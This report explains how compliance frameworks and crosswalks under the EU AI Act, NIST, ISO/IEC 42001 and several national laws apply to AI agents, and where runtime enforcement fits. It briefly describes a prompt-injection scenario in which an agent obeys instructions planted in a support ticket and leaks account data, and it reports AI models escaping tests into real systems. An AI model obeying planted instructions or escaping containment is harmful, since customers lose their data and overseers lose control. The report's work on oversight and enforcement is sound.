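# Multi-jurisdiction compliance frameworks for AI agents and the role of runtime enforcement

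## What compliance frameworks, AI agents and runtime enforcement are

A compliance framework is an organised set of controls, roles and records that an organisation uses to try to satisfy one or more laws or standards. Companies that operate in several countries build such frameworks to avoid running a separate programme, with its own paperwork and audits, for each law that applies to the same software. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little human involvement between steps. Agents have made compliance harder because much of a typical framework consists of things people do before a system goes into use or after something has happened, such as risk assessments, documentation and audits, while an agent acts between those points. Runtime enforcement is software that checks the actions an agent proposes while the agent is running,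 and allows, blocks or changes them, or escalates them to a person.

### How an agent differs from a system that answers

A chatbot that only returns text produces one answer per question, and a person usually reads it before anything else happens. In an AI agent, some of the text the language model produces is a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, such as a database query, a payment or an email. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. This repeats until the task is done, in a sequence that no programmer fixed in advance.

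*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the ordered steps of one run an execution path. Each step has a type of action, an input and an output. In older workflow software, a reviewer can read the path in the code. An agent's model selects each tool and its arguments at run time, based on what it has received so far, so the same agent may follow different paths on different runs of the same task. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Later steps also use what earlier steps retrieve. In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer-service agent opens a support ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data. Opening a ticket and answering a question about an account are harmless on their own, but this sequence of steps is a violation.

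Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a fuller list of an agent's defining features in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider tool calls the critical difference between an agent and a stand-alone language model. The other features are partly a matter of degree, since some agents need a person's confirmation for every action and others need none.

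The EU AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the preliminary view that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. An agent that runs on another company's language model therefore involves two regulated things, the model and the system around it, and often two companies with different duties.

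### A retailer's agent

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent with tools to look up orders, pay refunds and send marketing email. Its customers live in the EU, Colorado and Quebec.

Suppose a customer tells a retailer's AI agent that a parcel has not arrived. On one run, the agent might look up the order and reply that delivery is due tomorrow. On another run, given the same message, it might look up the order, pay a refund and email the customer a discount on the next purchase. Both runs use only tools that the retailer supplied, but a list of permitted tools is not enough to determine whether the second run is lawful. That depends on whether the retailer owed the refund, whether the customer had agreed to marketing, and which jurisdiction's rules apply.

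This agent fits the customer-service category in Nannini and colleagues' catalogue of agents, where typical actions involve order histories and refunds. For such an agent they list the AI Act's transparency rule and the EU's data-protection law, plus the Digital Services Act if the agent works on an online platform. It would be high-risk under the AI Act only if it were linked to credit or insurance decisions. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, likewise places customer-service chatbots among the applications with few or no duties under the Act. But the agent also has an email tool, and personalised outreach belongs to Nannini and colleagues' sales and marketing category, where the rules on profiling and electronic privacy also apply. Adding this one tool changes which laws matter, even though the model and most of the code stay the same.

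### The three instruments that most frameworks combine

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law covering AI systems and the parties involved with them. The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the Act. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. These duties include risk assessment, logging, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, the earliest of which apply from December 2027. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or similar system, and the Act adds no rules for the large number of remaining systems. A party's duties depend on its role. Under *Article 3*, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a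 system under its own authority for professional purposes. A retailer that buys the agent it uses is therefore a deployer, while one that builds an agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, which is now revising it. Its four functions are Govern, which covers policies, responsibilities and culture; Map, which covers the setting in which a system works and the people it may affect; Measure, which covers testing and tracking; and Manage, which covers the treatment of risks and the response to incidents. The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which states an outcome. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation may select among these rather than treat them as a checklist.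 Subcategory Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, but does not specify whether a person or a program does this, or how fast. Although the framework is voluntary, Dhiman (2026) points out in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that Colorado's original AI statute recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, before the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

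ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, intends it for any entity that develops, provides or uses AI. Its main requirements, in Clauses 4 to 10, follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as ISO's standards for quality and information security. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate, which an outside body grants after an audit. Dhiman notes that the certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) covers the certifiers themselves. The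 certificate is evidence of how the retailer governs its AI, but only indirect evidence of whether this agent pays the right refunds.

The three instruments cover many of the same subjects, which is why companies combine them. But they differ in legal force and in what they govern, so meeting the requirements of one does not mean meeting those of another.

### Obligations, controls, crosswalks and evidence

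Combining them takes a small vocabulary, and an agent that screens job applications, a high-risk use under the AI Act, shows how the terms fit together. The Act requires such a system to log its activity so that people can trace its results. The NIST framework's subcategory Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring of a system's behaviour in production. Each of these is an obligation: a single duty taken from a law or standard, small enough for an organisation to meet or miss on its own. (The word is a loose fit for voluntary guidance, but it is convenient to have one term for all the sources.)

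A control is a measure an organisation adopts to meet one or more obligations. Here it might be a program that logs every tool call, together with a named employee who reviews the log each week. A crosswalk is a documented mapping between the requirements of different laws and standards, and its entry for this control would cite both the Act's logging duty and Measure 2.4. An evidence artifact is a record that shows a control exists or operated, in this case the log and the employee's signed reviews. If nobody reads the log, the organisation might still meet the logging duty, but the monitoring would not be done. A crosswalk that lists both requirements under "logging" would obscure the difference.

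*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a framework for AI in road transport, draws 154 obligations from the three instruments: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework. Its crosswalk reduces these to 12 controls, supported by 20 evidence artifacts. The paper puts the Act's full set of high-risk obligations at about 45, but its count of 37 excludes procedural items such as those on CE marking, the EU's product-conformity label. Another team could reasonably split or merge the same articles and arrive at a different number.

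### When an organisation can check an agent

Controls act at different times. Before release, the retailer's testers might give the agent several hundred invented complaints and count how many refunds it gets wrong. Once the agent is in use, runtime monitoring records or scores its behaviour but cannot stop an action. A dashboard might alert staff when the day's refunds reach twice the usual total, but the money has already been paid by then. Runtime enforcement can stop the payment. For example, a program between the agent and the payment system might hold every refund above €200 until an employee approves it. In a later audit, an auditor might take a sample of last quarter's marketing emails and compare each one with the customer's record of consent.

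Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action during execution. They usually operate when the surrounding software dispatches a tool call, because a program can still inspect the action before it has any outside effect. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent must wait for human approval on orders above €5,000, an illustrative threshold.

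Some related measures are easy to confuse with runtime enforcement. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never refund more than €200" makes a large refund less likely, but, as Kaptein and colleagues stress, nothing prevents the refund if the model requests it anyway. Removing the email tool altogether is a design limit, which always works but also blocks the emails the customer wanted. Human approval counts as runtime enforcement if software holds the payment until an employee agrees, but not if the agent is merely instructed to ask first.

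An enforcement program also needs different information for different rules. It can apply a €200 limit by looking at one tool call. But suppose a rule forbids marketing email in any run in which the agent has opened a complaint. This rule is path-dependent, meaning that whether it allows an action depends on what the agent did earlier, so the program has to keep track of the run. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an external email, which could be a leak that can't be detected from either step alone.

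### The question and the main answers

Whether compliance frameworks are ineffective for AI agents without runtime enforcement depends largely on what "ineffective" means. A framework may succeed in the sense that the organisation meets the law or standard and can prove it, or in the sense that the agent does not do what the rules forbid. It can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. Koch observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls.

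Kaptein and colleagues give the firmest support for runtime evaluation, which they hold is "necessary for any path-dependent policy". They recommend that organisations also keep prompts, access restrictions and human approval, each of which they regard as useful but incomplete.

Koch argues that enforcement is one layer among several and that only some controls need it. Runtime guardrails should be kept for cases where a program can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is precise, and the harm has to be prevented. Architecture, human review and audit should handle the other cases.

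One could also argue that design limits, human approval and audit are enough by themselves for many agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, takes a similar approach. The OCC's (2026) framework for its bank examiners covers AI and agents under the name "Super Intelligence". Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of September 2026 prescribes this term for federal agencies. The framework's sixteen components include permitted use, human-in-the-loop controls, testing, performance monitoring and internal audit. None is headed "runtime enforcement", although a human-in-the-loop control amounts to enforcement when software holds the action until the person has decided.

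## Finding which duties apply to an agent in each jurisdiction

Which laws apply to an AI agent depends mainly on what it does and to whom, and very little on how it works internally. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers against starting with the technology, and base their twelve sequential compliance steps on an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider then matches each entry to the laws it triggers.

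In the retailer's case, the actions are order look-ups, refunds and marketing email. The data includes names, addresses, purchase histories and whatever customers write in their complaints, and some of it may go to the company that runs the language model. The connected systems are the order database, the payment service and the email platform. The affected people are mostly customers, but they also include gift recipients, who are easy to forget because they never talk to the agent.

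Many of the laws these entries trigger are not about AI. In Nannini and colleagues' mapping, a customer database triggers the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, and a payment gateway triggers the EU's payment-services directive. Cloud infrastructure can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements.

The inventory also has to record where the affected people are. The EU AI Act covers deployers in the EU, and also providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU (Article 2, reproduced with the Act's latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A retailer in Montreal whose agent answers a customer in Lyon is therefore likely to be covered.

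### Nine kinds of agent and one legal category

Neither the AI Act nor the draft technical standards that support it use "agent" as a legal category. Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, since a law that regulates AI systems in general does not need a new definition whenever the technology changes. Their paper appeared in April 2026, and the word entered the Act that July, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". It helps specify which kinds of system a body may assess, but it does not define an agent or place any duty on one.

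Nannini and colleagues sort agents by the work they do into nine categories: customer service, recruitment, coding, finance and accounting, sales and marketing, research, IT operations, healthcare, and personal assistance. Most share one design, but their legal positions differ widely. Recruitment agents are high-risk. So are clinical agents whose purpose makes them medical devices that need outside assessment, accounting agents that assess people's creditworthiness, and IT agents that manage critical infrastructure. Agents in the other categories usually aren't high-risk, but other laws still apply to them. A coding agent can fall under the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into a product, and an assistant that reads email has to comply with the GDPR.

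A system can be high-risk under Annex I of the Act, which lists laws on products such as medical devices, or under Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but its provider must document that assessment before release. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as an agent ranking job applicants normally would.

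A company can also change an agent's status by using it differently. If the retailer used its customer-service agent to sort job applications, it would change the system's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. This is also a problem for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms, because they can't predict how their customers will use them. Nannini and colleagues suggest that these companies either exclude high-risk uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest tier they can foresee.

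### What the AI Act demands of a running system

Some of the Act's main operational duties require records, one requires that people be able to intervene, and none expressly requires software to block an action automatically.

| AI Act provision | Who it binds | What the text demands | High-risk only? | Start date for stand-alone systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Arts. 12 and 19) | Provider | Recording | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
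| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Provider | Ability to intervene | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer's duties (Art. 26) | Deployer | Recording, monitoring, suspension of use | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency (Art. 50) | Provider and deployer | Notices and content marking | No | 2 August 2026 |
| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Provider | Recording and review | Yes | 2 August 2026, but see below |
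| Incident reports (Art. 73) | Provider | Reports after the event | Yes | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems, such as the start and end time of each use, but not for other systems. It therefore does not specify whether an agent's log must contain every tool call. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

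Human oversight comes closer to control over individual actions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to override its output and to halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Having this ability doesn't ensure that they use it in time. An agent that completes a run in a few seconds could finish before anyone presses the stop button. The article requires more only for remote biometric identification, where the deployer must not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

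Nannini and colleagues argue that when an agent can take irreversible actions, such as emailing a third party, Article 14 may require a way to intervene first, such as a confirmation prompt. In their reading, reviewing the action afterwards is not enough if the provider's risk assessment finds that this would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the risk assessment, and a provider that rates the remaining risk as acceptable does not have to seek approval beforehand.

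The Act comes closest to automatic blocking in its preamble. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar position from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use. Because instructions in a prompt cannot guarantee this, the researchers would give an agent that only summarises email read-only access to the inbox, which is a design limit. They also call for software to authorise each tool call individually. That would be runtime enforcement, but it is their view of good implementation and Article 15 does not mention it.

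The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers. They must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing internal-governance rules. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Unlike holding back one payment, suspension applies to the whole system, and only after somebody has noticed a problem.

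The chatbot notice comes from Article 50. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the article applies regardless of a system's risk class and binds providers of systems designed to interact directly with people. The article makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious. Its other paragraphs require machine-readable marks on synthetic content and the disclosure of deepfakes. Nannini and colleagues argue that for agents the notice duty extends to everyone whose rights or interests the agent affects, including a person whose account it changes through another company's software. The text plausibly covers someone who receives an agent's email, but a rule about direct interaction is harder to apply to someone who never communicates with the agent.

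The last two duties concern what providers learn after release. Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing experience with a system to spot any need for correction. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a recruitment agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could trigger a report even though nobody was physically hurt. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

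### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

High-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. According to its preamble, the duties were postponed because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess systems were late.

The amendment barely changed Article 50. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. The Commission's AI Office considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents.

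The amendment postpones only parts of Chapter III, so it does not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. However, both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The more natural reading is that no provider has to file an incident report until the classification rules apply, though the amendment does not say this explicitly.

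High-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not cover agents for long, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and it is unclear whether a new model would count as a significant design change.

### The dispute over what EU powers can reach

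In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) asked officials and lawyers whether the EU could do anything about several AI models that had strayed from tests into real companies' systems that year. The Commission said it already had "everything in place" and pointed out that providers of advanced models have duties from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, agreed that the powers exist, including access to models, independent evaluation and recall from the market, but he worried about whether the AI Office has the staff, expertise and political backing to use them.

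Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less sure about the powers themselves. The Act is product legislation, organised around the moment when a company places something on the market, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. Article 2 gives this doubt some support. It excludes testing and development before release but not testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that gets out of a closed test doesn't clearly fit either category. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a provider can announce that it has shut down the offending model and then continue with another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify what they can require, possibly including limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

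Little of this affects the retailer, whose agent is in service and plainly an AI system under the Act. Who supervises whom matters more. Under the July amendment, the AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group. If the retailer bought such a system, the AI Office would generally supervise the vendor, and a national authority would supervise the retailer.

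Nannini and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, which implies that the Act does apply to such agents.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR and in Quebec

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and its duties do not depend on the AI Act's risk classes. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rule may still apply when a human signs off at the end. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing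 a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in summer 2026.

Quebec's private-sector privacy act has had a rule on automated decisions, section 12.1, since September 2023. A business that uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so, no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must explain the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person must have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, section 12.1 applies however minor the decision's effect. Under the GDPR, a refusal to refund €15 might not count as a significant effect, although refusing money that the customer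 is legally owed could be a legal effect. In Quebec, the retailer must tell the customer that the refusal was fully automated, whatever the amount.

### Colorado's new law and the federal challenge

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement that is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

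The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies where automated technology "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, and essential public services. A company must give notice before using the technology this way, and a prominent public posting near the point of interaction is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the system's output. Companies must keep records for three years, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. None of these duties requires a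 program to stop a decision before it takes effect.

Customer-service triage, marketing and most product recommendations fall outside the law, and retail refunds are not among the seven areas it covers. But if the retailer let its agent decide who may pay in instalments, that could well count as a lending service, and the duties would then apply.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Colorado's 2024 act drew a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. But an executive order cannot override a state statute without action by Congress or a court, so the retailer still has to plan for January.

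### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, although the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. It covers foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users. Companies must tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. High-impact uses, which include hiring and loan screening, also require a risk-management plan, human supervision, documentation, and a way to explain results as far as technically possible.

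China has no single AI statute. Its personal-information law, in force since November 2021, bars unreasonable price discrimination through automated decisions and lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on them. Marketing aimed at individuals by automated means must come with a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse. Measures on public generative AI services followed in August 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. The 2023 measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to act promptly to stop generating and transmitting it, a duty that the AI Act's operational articles lack. The duty begins with discovery, so it doesn't require providers to check every output beforehand, but they must halt particular outputs and not only report on them.

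### Two agents at the same company

Suppose the retailer also buys an agent that screens applicants for jobs in its shops. Both agents might run on the same language model. The table lists their main duties in the retailer's three markets, assuming the vendors are the providers and the retailer is the deployer.

| Source of duty | Customer-service agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vendor: AI notice and content marking. Retailer: support for staff's AI literacy | The same, plus, from 2 December 2027, logs, human oversight, monitoring, notice to applicants and incident reports |
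| GDPR | Lawful use of customer data; an end to marketing when a customer objects | Lawful use of applicants' data; human intervention if rejections are solely automated |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | None under the new AI law while the agent stays out of its seven areas | Notice, explanation within 30 days of a rejection, correction, human review, three years of records |
| Quebec | Notice of fully automated refund decisions; explanation and a chance to be heard | The same for fully automated rejections |

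For the recruitment agent, Colorado's duties take effect eleven months before the EU's high-risk duties. The tests for an automated decision also differ. If the agent ranks the applicants and a manager reads the files and chooses, Quebec's section 12.1 probably does not apply, because the decision isn't exclusively automated. Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. Whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply depends on how heavily the manager relies on the ranking.

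Far fewer duties apply to the customer-service agent under laws written for AI, but older laws also apply because it can send email. In the EU, a company generally needs a person's consent before sending marketing email, with an exception for marketing similar products to existing customers. Canada's anti-spam law, which covers the customers in Quebec, also requires consent, though it can be implied from a recent purchase. US federal law lets a company send marketing email until the recipient opts out. The same discount offer can therefore be lawful in Denver and unlawful in Lyon or Montreal. None of these laws specifies how a company should prevent unlawful emails, but each prohibits sending them, so a complete log of the agent's activity would not make such an email lawful.

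## Building one set of controls for several jurisdictions

Once a company has found its duties in each jurisdiction, it can run a separate compliance programme for every law, or it can build a crosswalk and run a single programme. To build a crosswalk, a team splits each law or standard into single obligations and groups those that require the same action on the same object, such as keeping a risk register up to date. Each group becomes one control. An obligation with no match stays in the framework as an extension that applies only under its own law. The team then links every control to the clauses behind it and to the evidence artifacts that show it operated, so an auditor can start from any one law and find the right records.

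The hard part is deciding which duties are similar enough to share a control. The team needs to merge enough of them to avoid a separate set of controls for each law, without making the controls so vague that they leave out a specific duty.

### How UGAF-ITS turns 154 obligations into 12 controls

UGAF-ITS, the road-transport framework, has unusually explicit rules for matching. Butt and colleagues designed it for AI systems spread across three tiers (vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services), which often belong to different organisations. Its crosswalk has five phases.

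In the first phase, the researchers extracted the 154 obligations. The ISO/IEC 42001 obligations consist of the 38 controls in Annex A and 17 requirements from the standard's main clauses. They excluded ten of NIST's 72 subcategories because these deal with organisational profiling and stakeholder engagement, which come before any control. In the second phase, they labelled each obligation by subject, type of duty, kind of evidence, responsible role, tier and stage of the system's life.

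The third phase compares obligations in pairs, using three tests:

- Intent: two obligations can merge only if they name the same object and require the same action on it. Similar wording is not enough.
- Evidence: if one artifact would satisfy an assessor for both obligations, the control needs only that artifact. If not, the obligations still merge, but the control needs several artifacts.
- Strictness: the researchers check whether every way of meeting one obligation would also meet the other.

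In the fourth phase, a strictness test determines what the merged control requires. Obligation A is stricter than obligation B if every implementation that satisfies A also satisfies B, but not the reverse. The control then adopts A. If each allows implementations that the other doesn't, the control requires both. The rule covers only obligations that someone inside the deployment can carry out, and the team records its reasons for each tie-break. The fifth phase linked the resulting 12 controls to 20 evidence artifacts.

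For risk management, the control simply adopts the AI Act's requirement for a continuous process throughout a system's life, which Butt and colleagues judge stricter than ISO's review cycle and NIST's voluntary guidance. For human oversight, the Act specifies how people must be able to intervene, while ISO/IEC 42001, as the researchers read it, requires a documented process for managing oversight. A company could do either without the other, so the controls require both.

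The paper also follows one group of twelve obligations on datasets from start to finish. Four come from ISO, five from Article 10 of the AI Act and three from NIST. The intent test separates checking the quality of data from examining it for unfair bias, which produces two controls. For data quality, Article 10 is more detailed than the ISO text and sets the objective. One paragraph of Article 10 permits, under certain conditions, the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. Neither ISO nor NIST has anything comparable, so this paragraph stays as an extension. A single data-quality report serves as evidence for both controls.

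### What the UGAF-ITS results measure

Butt and colleagues wrote software that takes a description of a transport system, switches on the controls relevant to the system's tiers, and counts the obligations and documents those controls cover. They ran it on four invented systems.

| Scenario | Tiers | AI components | Owners | Average coverage | Artifacts, against documents under separate compliance | Reduction |
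|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban intersection | Vehicle, roadside, cloud | 12 | 3 | 91.7% | 20 against 37 | 45.9% |
| Highway corridor | Vehicle, roadside, cloud | 7 | 3 | 91.7% | 20 against 37 | 45.9% |
| Bus corridor | Roadside, cloud | 5 | 2 | 91.7% | 18 against 36 | 50.0% |
| Rural intersection | Roadside | 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 12 against 16 | 25.0% |

Coverage is the share of the extracted obligations that the active controls address. In the three-tier systems, it is 94.5% for ISO/IEC 42001, 91.9% for the AI Act and 88.7% for NIST, and 80% of the artifacts serve all three. The remaining gaps are mostly organisational or regulatory procedures, such as management reviews and product registration. The urban and highway systems score the same because the software activates controls by tier, regardless of how many components a tier contains, so the four scenarios effectively test three configurations.

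The reduction in evidence depends on the baseline, a list of the documents a company would write if it handled each framework separately. Butt and colleagues drew up the list themselves, with 15 documents for ISO/IEC 42001, 12 for the AI Act and 10 for NIST, and published it so that others can change it. A document counts in a scenario if an active tier can produce it. If the document supports any of the 12 controls, at least one of the controls it supports must also be active. The three-tier reduction falls to 39.4% with 33 documents in the baseline and rises to 51.2% with 41.

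Four of the 37 documents support none of the 12 controls: internal audit results, management reviews, the EU declaration of conformity and a record of governance roles. A company that adopted UGAF-ITS would still need most of these. If the 20 artifacts include no equivalent, the fairer comparison is 24 documents against 37, which would still be a useful reduction of about 35%.

The software also found every link between obligations, controls and artifacts intact, but it could check only the links the researchers had entered, so it could not detect discrepancies that leave those links intact. In the data-quality example, the control's final list of sources omits three of the twelve obligations without explanation and includes a NIST subcategory from outside the group. The catalogue also cites ISO controls numbered up to A.18, although the standard's nine control objectives run from A.2 to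 A.10.

Butt and colleagues state that their results do not establish operational readiness. They tested whether the catalogue is consistent and how it behaves when the architecture changes, but not whether practitioners agree with it or it works in the field. No transport operator supplied data or reviewed the scenarios. No second team has independently coded the obligations, though the researchers plan to have two practitioners code a sample of 30. The coverage measure also gives a binding EU duty the same weight as a voluntary NIST outcome.

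The number of controls matters less than one might expect. The researchers regrouped the same obligations into eight controls, one for each subject area, and could not distinguish the result from the original on any of their measures of quality. With 36 controls, each drew on only one framework, so the benefit of merging was lost. They prefer 12 because it separates activities that happen at different stages and often have different owners, such as designing a means of human oversight and using it.

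### Starting from risks instead of laws

A team can also start with what might go wrong and add the laws afterwards. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, describe 50 risk scenarios of 15 types, ranging from privacy breaches to environmental harm. They wrote at least one control for each scenario, then merged the resulting 100-plus controls into 41. On average, each control addresses about four scenarios.

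The controls are deliberately general. A company adds the tasks that a particular law requires, which make up the control's "configuration." For example, New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the laws mapped to a control that requires fairness testing. The law also requires a specific calculation of disparate impact, which the company adds to the configuration as a task. Local differences are thus part of the control itself, whereas UGAF-ITS handles them in separate extensions.

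To validate the framework, Eisenberg and colleagues mapped it to Colorado's 2024 AI act. They report that existing controls matched 13 of 14 requirements, although their appendix lists only 12. No existing control covered the duty to disclose any algorithmic discrimination that a company discovered, so they added a 42nd control, on incident response.

Colorado has since replaced that act with a law that drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The framework's impact-assessment control therefore no longer has a basis in Colorado law, but its disclosure and appeals controls remain relevant. The new duty to keep records for three years needs its own entry, perhaps as a configuration of the existing logging control. Eisenberg and colleagues hoped that companies could invest in controls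 without fearing that a change in the law would waste the effort. This has been partly true in Colorado, where much of the control library is still usable but the mapping needs redoing.

All three researchers worked at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend such software in their paper as a way to speed up adoption. Their main interviews were with six or seven colleagues. They used language models to draft the implementation guidance, and one to three of these colleagues reviewed it for each control. They acknowledge that nobody has independently assessed compliance and that the framework doesn't measure how much any control reduces a risk. Most of the evidence for the controls comes from people with an interest in their success, though that doesn't make the controls wrong. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which proposes a complementary scheme, praises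 the framework's operational maturity but warns that a correctly mapped control can still go unenforced.

### Sorting requirements in Canada

Canada is a good test for a crosswalk because its federal and provincial rules differ in both content and scope. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, adapts the NIST framework to them in four steps:

1. Extract the requirements from each jurisdiction and label them by NIST function, stage of the system's life, level of impact and affected party.
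2. Compare them and sort them into overlapping, complementary and conflicting requirements.
3. Design controls that satisfy them, and produce each jurisdiction's documents from one shared set of records.
4. Check every requirement against the controls and plan how to close any gaps.

Etemad counted 127 requirements from the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, of which 23 overlap. For example, a single control can cover the overlapping requirements to notify people affected by AI if its wording includes each jurisdiction's elements. Complementary requirements deal with different aspects of the same subject, so a company has to meet all of them. For instance, the federal government's algorithmic impact assessment scores a system's overall risk, while Quebec's privacy assessment covers personal information. Etemad suggests combining the two in one exercise. The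 counts are approximate at best, since the paper gives a federal total of 47 requirements but divides them into seven groups that add up to 57.

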